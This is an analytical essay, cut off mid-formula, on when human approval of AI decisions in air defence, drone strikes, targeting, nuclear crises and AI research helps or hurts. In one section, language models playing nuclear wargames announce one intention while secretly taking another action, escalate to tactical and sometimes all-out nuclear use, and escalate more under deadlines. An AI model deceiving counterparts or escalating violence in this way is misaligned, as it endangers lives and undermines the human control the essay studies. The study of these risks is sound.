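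These cases help explain why human checks fail. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute but almost no information except the computer's conclusion, so their approval added little. Rogers had several minutes and correct data, but his crew misread it. A person needs both independent information and enough time to use it in order to improve on the machine's decision.

Training matters too. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's decades of work on the system as an army psychologist. People are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right, and Patriot crews had to stay alert through long periods of boredom for perhaps one minute of crisis. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. An advice-only force has the same problem if its officers have learned to approve whatever the adviser recommends.

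Newer equipment hasn't eliminated these mistakes. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected safely.

### What American policy allows

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before they enter service.

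The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this review. A machine may select and attack objects, but not people, to protect a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" if an operator supervises it. These weapons still go through ordinary testing and procurement. The exemption fits Phalanx closely. It requires supervision but not approval of each shot, which a Phalanx operator cannot give.

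The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot from other weapons either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says the United States does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision clarified the review process without adding major limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

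On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned that weaker safeguards could lead to more friendly fire. He also feared that enemies might trick hastily built weapons into causing accidents so that allies would expel American forces.

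The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 exemption seems to remain in force. An order meant to remove barriers to rapid deployment is unlikely to make it stricter. The Pentagon is also planning a command for autonomous warfare, with a target of October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

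### Rules an advice-only force would need

An advice-only force has to adopt pre-authorised rules against the fastest missiles or accept that more of them will get through. The test for isolating a laptop automatically also applies here. Suppose that waiting for approval raises a real missile's chance of hitting by 50 percentage points, and that a hit kills 37 people, the number who died on the *Stark*. If a mistaken shot would kill two aircrew, firing at once saves lives on average when more than about 10% of alarms are real. If it would kill 290 airline passengers, the threshold rises to about 94%.

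The rules for automatic fire should therefore be narrow. A ship could fire automatically at anything very low, very fast and heading towards it, because no airliner flies like that. A person would decide whether to fire at higher and slower objects. An aircraft flying at 200 metres a second takes more than three minutes to cover 40 km, which is enough time for that person to read an adviser's warning. Patriot's criteria in 2003 were too broad, since the people who approved them evidently didn't foresee that a Tornado coming in to land would meet them.

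An AI adviser can do most of its work before an attack. It can test proposed rules against records of friendly flights, suggest when to switch to automatic, and warn the crew that friendly aircraft are about to cross the area. A rival whose AI agent chooses targets during the attack has an advantage when missiles behave in ways the rules don't cover, or when decoys and cheap drones arrive together and there are too few interceptors for all of them. If the ship survives, the advice-only force can revise its rules afterwards.

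A force that rejected even narrow rules would have to give up Phalanx's automatic mode, the last defence against a missile that all other defences had missed. It could partly compensate by keeping ships farther from hostile coasts and relying on aircraft for earlier warning, but a base on land can't move out of range.

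## Drones and AI-assisted targeting

A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but most military decisions allow more time. A pilot or drone that reacts faster may still win a single fight, and a headquarters that works faster can strike more targets in a day. Waiting for a person to decide can lose a close-range fight, but a headquarters can often make up for the delay by adding staff.

### AI pilots in simulated and real dogfights

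In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none. According to Aviation Today (2020), an air force weapons instructor who co-hosted the event called the agent's targeting "superhuman" but warned that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. The agents also hadn't yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft (Defense News, 2024).

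From December 2022, DARPA and the air force let AI agents fly a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot over two weeks. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during these fights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. DARPA's programme manager declined to tell Air & Space Forces Magazine who won, because the results were classified.

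The public evidence that AI beats human pilots comes from a simulator that gave the AI perfect information. Even so, a close-range gun fight is about the worst situation for a pilot relying on an advice-only AI, because the pilot would have to hear each suggestion and carry it out while the other aircraft was already turning.

### Why AI guidance makes drones hit more often

Much of the fighting in Ukraine now involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that most missions with cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50%. *Terminal guidance* hands the last part of the flight to software:

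1. The pilot flies towards the area and searches for a target on the video.
2. The pilot marks a target, such as a truck, and flips a switch.
3. Software on the drone tracks the truck's image and steers towards it.
4. If the radio link fails, the drone carries on to the truck.

CSIS estimates that such guidance raises the success rate to about 70 to 80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with a guidance module costing about $70. DroneXL (2026) reports a direct-hit rate of over 70% for the Bumblebee, a drone from a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, but the figure comes from a sales pamphlet.

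These numbers are consistent, but they come largely from people who make or sell the systems. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) found that developers claimed 80% while commanders at the front reported mixed results. A "success" may also mean any hit on a tank, even one that doesn't destroy it. Still, a large improvement seems likely, since Ukraine has put guidance on so many drones.

The pilot still chooses the target, so little of the improvement comes from choosing targets faster. AI guidance helps when the drone loses its radio link. Russian jammers can cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, when the pilot needs it most, and hills and buildings also block the signal. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) quotes a pilot who hit what looked like a tank 20 km away and said he could not have done it without the guidance.

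Faster reactions help against moving targets. CSIS reports that the signal can lag by two to three seconds, and a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. Software on the drone can steer without that lag, but a person has already decided to attack the truck.

The software also replaces scarce skill. At the midpoint of each range, an ordinary pilot succeeds 12.5% of the time, an expert 40% and a guided drone 75%. Expertise alone would close about 44% of the gap between the ordinary pilot and the guided drone. But experts take a long time to train, while a soldier can learn to use the guidance in half an hour to a day.

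Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries video and commands, so jamming can't break the link, but a person steers them all the way. Their growing use suggests that quick machine decisions aren't the main attraction of autonomous drones, since a cable doesn't provide them. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Ukraine's forces received 374,000 of them in 2025 and almost as many again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). A Ukrainian drone operator told Gwara Media (2026) that 90% of the drones Russia uses for attacks in his area have cables, some of them 50 km long.

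In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) instead see a shorter decision cycle as the main value of AI. But their assessment covers software that sorts drone video and satellite images for commanders as well as guidance on the drone. They also find that people keep control of decisions to kill.

### One operator, several drones

Cable-guided drones can't reach supply lines deep behind the front. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) describes how AI guidance spread from short-range drones in 2025 to medium-range ones in 2026. The best known medium-range model is the Hornet, also made by a company that Schmidt backs. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance.

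Nobody seems to have published a reliable hit rate for the Hornet. RSIS (2026) reports that analysts assessed 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May by drones of this class, but analysts can count only strikes they see evidence of. *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev, 2026) reports that one unit now makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week. The unit's deputy drone commander gave the Hornet much of the credit, but also mentioned better tactics, experienced crews, closer work with intelligence units and quicker decisions. The Hornet is also cheap and plentiful, so crews can launch one after another.

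When a Hornet drone finds a vehicle, the operator places a cursor over it and confirms the attack. If the flight takes an hour and the confirmation ten seconds, removing the operator would save 0.3% of the time. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps said that the AI could find and attack a target unaided, but that his unit's policy was to leave the decision to the operator. The software still lets the unit launch several drones at once. If each hour-long flight needs ten minutes of human attention, one operator can handle up to six drones.

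Another drawback of confirmation is that it requires a working link. A drone that loses contact after its operator has marked a truck can finish the attack, but one that loses contact earlier can't attack at all, whereas a fully autonomous drone could keep searching for targets. The Azov officer put jamming at only about 10% of Russia's counter-drone effort in 2026, alongside nets, interceptors and soldiers with shotguns, so drones may not often lose contact this way on his routes.

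An autonomous drone would also make mistakes that a person might prevent. Kate Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software could distinguish a tank from a human, but that nobody had solved how to distinguish a soldier from a civilian. DroneXL reports that Ukraine would not let deep-strike drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

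An advice-only force could probably use terminal guidance as a pre-authorised rule, since the person who marks the target knows what the drone will attack. It couldn't let the drone choose the target.

### How Maven proposes targets

The US military's Maven Smart System brings together satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how an attack proceeds:

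1. Image-recognition software marks possible targets with yellow boxes.
2. A person checks the label and selects a target.
3. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, by time, distance and fuel.
4. A person chooses one and orders the strike.
5. Staff watch the result on the same screen.

Maven is therefore mostly an adviser. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. A force that uses AI only for advice can get all of this saving in staff, although an exercise is easier than a war and some of the saving comes from putting everything on one screen, which doesn't take much intelligence.

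Palantir, which builds Maven, claims even larger savings. Its chief technology officer said that choosing a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 and one person two weeks in 2026, according to Rudaw. That would cut labour by a factor of 650 to 1,300. He was promoting his company's product, and the comparison does not account for how carefully anyone checked the targets.

Anthropic, whose model Claude provided Maven's language functions, refused in 2026 to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

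### How many targets people can review

If each of N reviewers works H hours a day and spends m minutes on a target, together they clear

N × H × 60/m targets a day

At five minutes a target, twenty reviewers working ten hours clear 2,400 a day.

| Time per target | Cleared by 20 reviewers in a day | Reviewers needed for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 36,000 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 2,400 | 9 |
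| 30 minutes | 400 | 50 |
| 2 hours | 100 | 200 |

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the number of targets that the American and Israeli armed forces said they hit in recent campaigns. Vision of Humanity gives the later American total for Iran.

| Campaign | Targets | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | More than 1,000 | 52 days | About 20 |
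| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 | 12 days | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, from October 2023 | 11,000 | 23 days | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | 1,600 | First day | 1,600 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 | About 4,000 | First 4 days | 1,000 |
| United States in Iran, to 9 April 2026 | More than 13,000 | 41 days | About 320 |

These figures are uncertain because armed forces count targets differently and Airwars had to estimate Israel's share of the early strikes on Iran. But even if they were off by half, twenty people could have spent five minutes on each target on the busiest day. At the average American rate in Iran, 32 reviewers could have spent an hour on each target. A headquarters that needed 2,000 fewer staff because of Maven could make 100 of them reviewers, who could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets a day.

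In five minutes, a reviewer can look at an image and a summary, but can't trace where the intelligence came from or find out whether a building has changed use. Some targets also move. If a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after a drone spots it, a five-minute review takes up half the time available to decide, and adding reviewers doesn't shorten the review.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

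Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the Iran war, said that people always make the final decision to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Critics doubt that such decisions mean much when people must make so many of them. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' fears that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that routine use of AI may lead armed forces to sacrifice human consideration for speed.

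The strongest evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to verify each target independently.

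If the officers' account is right, the army had time for longer reviews. Twenty reviewers could have spent five minutes on each of the 37,000 names in about 15 days. The army apparently either chose speed or trusted the system too much. At an error rate of 10%, the list would have contained about 3,700 mistakes. A review that caught 80% of them would have left 740, but a glance to confirm that the target was male would have missed nearly all.

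There is much less evidence about review in Iran. An American strike on 28 February hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites American officials who said that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding doesn't establish that Maven proposed the school or that a reviewer rushed the decision, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted that it was unclear exactly how the system was used.

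More time won't help if reviewers, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, see little beyond what the computer shows them. Rudaw cites a report that Maven can also assess the legal grounds for a strike. A reviewer who reads Maven's description of a building and then its assessment that bombing it is lawful has no independent check on either.

### What else limits a campaign

Human review was probably not the main limit on American strikes in Iran, because the number of strikes fell well below the number of targets that people could approve. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, up from fewer than 100 before the military added AI. After three weeks, American forces were striking 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. That is 6 to 10% of Maven's reported capacity, and 13 to 21% of what twenty reviewers could clear at five minutes each.

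Other parts of planning a strike take much longer than a review. Hvylya describes how planners check lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, specialists match bombs to targets, and staff write orders, typically for two days ahead. Removing a five-minute review from a two-day process saves less than 0.2% of the time. The article also mentions warnings that the campaign was using munitions at a rate the United States might not be able to sustain.

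The opening day in Iran, with more than 1,000 targets, may reflect preparation as much as speed, since planners can build such a list before a war starts. Israel's strikes on Lebanon in 2024 fell from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 later that week. In Yemen in 2025, the United States already had Maven but struck only about 20 targets a day, presumably because its government wanted a smaller campaign.

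AI can still ease a shortage of targets. According to +972, Israel's air force used to run out of worthwhile targets in Gaza when it struck 100 to 200 a day, and an AI system called Habsora let it continue at a higher rate for much longer. Habsora sped up the search for targets, and an advice-only force can use AI for that too. A rival that also removed human review of the targets would gain little unless it had far more aircraft and bombs, or mostly fought targets that move within minutes.

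### Boyd's loop

People who think the faster side wins often cite John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. On the popular reading, a side that completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation before its opponent can respond. According to Al-Monitor, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, similarly argued that a system that cuts the time between finding and striking a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. But after three weeks, American forces still found hundreds of targets a day to strike in Iran, so Iran was evidently not obsolete.

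Boyd put orientation at the centre, by which he meant using experience and new information to make sense of a situation. In his 1987 briefing *Organic Design for Command and Control*, he argued that orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act. If a force misunderstands what it sees, speeding up makes it act on the mistake sooner. If 10% of its targets are wrong, doubling the number of strikes doubles the number of strikes on wrong targets.

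AlphaDogfight fits the popular reading best, but the simulator gave the agent the exact positions of both aircraft, which spared it much of the orienting. Over Ukraine, a pilot does most of the orienting before the drone takes over for the last few seconds.

Each side in Ukraine also goes through a slower loop, in which it learns to defeat the other's equipment. The Azov officer told TWZ that a frequency can work today and be jammed within a month, and that the side that adapts faster will win. But an hour spent approving a change adds only about 0.14% to a month-long cycle. An AI adviser that worked out a week earlier why drones were missing their targets would save far more time than the approval took.

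Russian crews have painted black and white stripes on their trucks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The Hornet operators whom Okunev met were glad to see them keep painting, which suggests that the stripes don't work. But if a pattern did work, a drone that chose its own targets would fly past the truck, while an operator watching the video could still put the cursor on it.

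## Nuclear crises: when delay protects

The slower side usually loses a dogfight or a race to trade on outdated prices. In a nuclear crisis, both sides lose if either acts on a mistake, and nobody can recall a launched missile. A government that waits may discover that there was no attack, but if the attack is real, it risks losing its weapons or the people who have to decide how to respond.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

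Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and a red screen displayed the word "launch". Within minutes the computer had reported five American missiles and changed its warning to "missile strike". Petrov told the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

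Procedure required Petrov to rely on the computer's readings and inform the leadership without delay, although no rule limited how long he could think. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. He later put the odds that night at 50-50.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes several reasons Petrov had to doubt the alarm. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, and a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were known to happen. The satellites' pictures showed no launch, and radar operators told Petrov they saw no missiles. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov had independent information and several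 minutes to use it, both of which the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 lacked.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks a war was extremely unlikely in any case. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and in an earlier post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), Podvig counts at least three levels above Petrov that would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the leaders could have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. The BBC's version, in which retaliation was almost certain, depends on a launch-on-warning policy that the Soviet Union didn't have. Still, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack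 in such a tense year.

One officer's good judgement proves little about officers in general, but Podvig describes other mistakes that people caught. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander showing the system to a visitor ran a simulated Chinese attack without telling headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an alert order to about 30 missile command centres, and staff at all but one recognised the mistake.

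If each reviewer missed one false alarm in 30, three reviewers in a row would all miss only one in 27,000. That holds only if they judge independently, but officers who look at the same faulty data may well make the same mistake. The historical record is also biased, because if a false alarm had started a nuclear war, there might be no one left to study it.

Americans came close to acting on a false alarm too. In 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was one minute from calling President Jimmy Carter to recommend retaliation when he learned that the warning came from a simulation. If the staff had taken slightly longer to find the error, Carter would have had to decide based on false information.

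### How a flash war could start

A *flash war* is a conflict that automated forces escalate faster than leaders can stop it. The name recalls the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another's sales. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists such wars among the risks people expect from military AI. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars call combat too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

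Suppose two countries' systems answer each other's moves every two seconds and the leaders need five minutes to confer. The systems make 150 moves in that time. If each reply is 10% more forceful than the last, the force doubles about every 15 seconds. If each is 10% weaker, the exchange dies out before the leaders have finished talking. Speed leaves no time to intervene when replies grow stronger, though it doesn't cause escalation by itself. No authority can halt two hostile armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone.

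The time needed to move forces also limits the danger. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to get into position, while a cyberattack can take effect in seconds. Automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun fire only at objects that come close, so they are less likely to start an escalation than weapons that search for targets in enemy territory. A flash war could more easily start with attacks on communications or satellites, which could then lead leaders to believe that a nuclear strike was coming.

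### RAND's wargame

RAND, an American research organisation, tested these ideas in a wargame and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The scenario set a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all of which had AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the main moves:

1. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision system, with little effect.
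2. Japan and the United States held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on fully automatic. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China blockaded a single Japanese port with a single destroyer. The Americans couldn't see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
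5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and declared victory.

The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding contributed at least as much to the escalation. China apparently considered it safe to attack uncrewed machines, but the allies responded by killing a crew.

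In the game, China left many decisions to AI but put people in the line of fire, whereas Japan and the United States kept people in charge and sent machines forward. The allies' approach was less likely to escalate the conflict, but it gave China the initiative. Losing the initiative was the slower side's clearest disadvantage. However, this was a single game whose outcome depended on the players, and it covered a conventional war rather than a nuclear one.

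### Crises played by language models

Language models have since played the leaders themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash command two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Some nuclear moves also accidentally escalated further than the player had chosen, and only that player was told it was an accident.

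At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one threatened a strategic attack on the other's homeland. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
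| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages represent three cases of all-out war. Payne attributes GPT-5.2's two cases to the random accidents, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as the model's choice. Gemini chose the third deliberately. No model ever picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, and opponents backed down only 25% of the time after a nuclear move. In the terms of the flash-war example, replies mostly didn't get weaker.

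GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. These scenarios also differed in other ways, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time. Still, a model that gives cautious advice in a slow test may not do so when its user says there are ten minutes left.

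The rates themselves are weak evidence about real crises. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory, and an all-out strike could win unless both players launched one in the same turn. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

Two earlier studies, both from 2024, had similar results. According to Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

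Restricting AI to advice doesn't remove this risk. A president who asks for options and receives only forceful ones may choose a forceful one. James Johnson, a security scholar, argues that AI decision support is destabilising because it replaces human empathy and intuition. That seems too sweeping, since an AI adviser that pointed out the missing radar evidence in 1983 would have supported Petrov. A government can also ask its adviser for reasons to doubt an alarm, which takes less trust than asking whether to launch.

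### The case for a fast response

The opposing argument is that a slow decision-maker invites attack. If a rival believes it can destroy a country's missiles or kill its leaders before they agree on a response, striking first becomes more attractive. Automatic retaliation would remove that temptation. It might also make threats more believable, because nobody could back down at the last moment. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automation may make nuclear threats more credible in this way.

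Soviet planners considered such a system, often called the Dead Hand. As Podvig describes it, a reserve command post would have launched the surviving missiles automatically if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. The Soviet Union would have switched the system on in a crisis and told its adversary. The leadership didn't support the plan enough to adopt it, and the system never operated in this mode.

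Automatic retaliation makes nuclear war less likely only if

attacks deterred per year > mistaken launches per year

An automatic launch system that halves the yearly chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1% would do more harm than good if it launched by mistake more than once in a thousand years. The Soviet warning network produced at least three notable false alarms between January 1978 and September 1983, so automatic launch on warning would have far exceeded that limit. The Dead Hand's conditions were much stricter, and none of those three alarms would have triggered it because there were no explosions.

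### Forces that can wait

A *secure second-strike force* can survive a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Countries protect such forces by hiding missiles on submarines, moving them on trucks or placing them in hardened silos. The attacker then gains little from striking first, and the defender loses little by waiting.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. If confirming the attack takes ten minutes, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes five, a leader who wants to launch before the missiles land has about 15 minutes to decide. An AI that halved the confirmation time would give the leader five more minutes. If the country's nuclear forces can survive the attack, the leader can take hours or days to decide.

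| Policy | When leaders order a launch | Result of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Before any warhead lands | They may start a nuclear war |
| Launch under attack | After the first explosions | No explosions, so no launch |
| Second strike | After riding out the attack | No explosions, so no launch |

The Soviet Union chose the second strike around 1970 and began moving towards launch under attack in the early 1980s. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, though those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. At that rate, a country that waits until after an attack to retaliate, and needs 30 surviving launchers to do so, has to build 200. It also needs protected communications and backup command posts, or orders may never reach the surviving launchers.

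AI could weaken these forces even without an attack. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports RAND's warning that even a modest improvement in combining data on the location of enemy missiles might seriously undermine a country's sense of security. If better tracking cut the survival rate from 15% to 5%, only ten of the 200 launchers would survive. An advice-only country can also do this tracking, which may frighten its rival into adopting faster launch procedures.

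Since 2020, Russia's doctrine has mentioned the option of launching on warning. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain, since the reasons for the older Soviet approach haven't changed.

### What states have agreed

According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment that also covered actions critical to informing that decision. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is a binding treaty.

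The Biden-Xi statement would allow AI to do almost everything before the final decision. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a warning of a missile launch over Korea would probably pass through automated processing and several networks before it reached a person. A leader who sees only the end result may formally make the decision but have no way to question that result.

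The newest proposal is broader and concerns AI in general. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is so far only a proposal.

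### How anyone could check

A promise to keep humans in control is much harder to verify than a limit on missiles. Inspectors can count launchers, but no nuclear power will let a rival read the software that controls its weapons. Even if one did, its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

Outside observers could time a country's responses during exercises. If a launch procedure finished faster than a person could read the warning, they would know it was automated. A slow procedure wouldn't prove that a person was involved, because a programmer can easily add a delay.

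Physical barriers offer better evidence. In the early decades of its arsenal, the Soviet Union stored warheads apart from many of its missiles, and special crews had to join them before a launch. Inspectors could verify this arrangement with seals and cameras, and no software could bypass it. But it wouldn't work for submarines on patrol, which carry their warheads with them, and a country with vulnerable storage sites would worry about losing all its warheads in a first strike.

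Countries could also exchange records of false alarms and show one another how people check a warning. These exchanges work only if governments are honest, which depends partly on why they automate. A government that wants automatic retaliation to deter its enemies has to tell them about it, as Soviet planners intended to do, but one that automates to launch a surprise attack more quickly would want to hide it. Because the hidden system is harder to detect, a country's best protection against it is a force that can survive the first strike.

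## AI research and economic growth: when a small gap in speed compounds

A company that takes a day longer than its rival over one decision loses little, but losing a day in every round of work can do more harm. Research and economic growth build on earlier results, so a repeated delay can put an actor further behind each year, even if it never misses a deadline.

### Starting late and growing more slowly

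Suppose two actors grow at the same rate g, and one of them is L years late. The leader stays ahead by the constant factor

exp(g × L)

where exp is the exponential function. An economy that grows by 3% a year but runs one year late is always about 3% smaller than the leader. If the two start level but grow at different rates, g₁ and g₂, the leader's advantage after t years is

exp((g₁ − g₂) × t)

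and it keeps increasing. The table applies both formulas to an economy and to an AI laboratory. The leading laboratory improves its models fourfold a year on some measure of capability, which is an arbitrary figure. Each entry is the leader's size or capability divided by the follower's.

| Years | Economy one year late | Economy growing by 2% instead of 3% | Laboratory three months late | Laboratory with a growth rate one-fifth lower |
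|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 16 |

Human review can cause a fixed delay or a growing one. Suppose a laboratory takes 180 days to build a model and its staff then spend 30 days checking it. If work on the next model continues during the checks, the laboratory is always 30 days late. If the next model has to wait for the checks, each generation takes 210 days and the growth rate falls by a seventh. The laboratory then needs five years and ten months to get where a rival that skips the checks was after five years.

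An actor that can copy its rivals' discoveries within two years can't fall more than two years behind them in knowledge, however slow its own research is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best model anyone can download scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. The downloadable model's developers don't restrict themselves to advice-only AI, but the figure suggests that followers can stay fairly close to the leaders.

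### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, estimated what an entire economy would lose by limiting itself to AI tools. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work. In "Agent World", it can also replace workers and researchers, and the economy can add more agents by buying more computers. Output in the two worlds is

Tool World: K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

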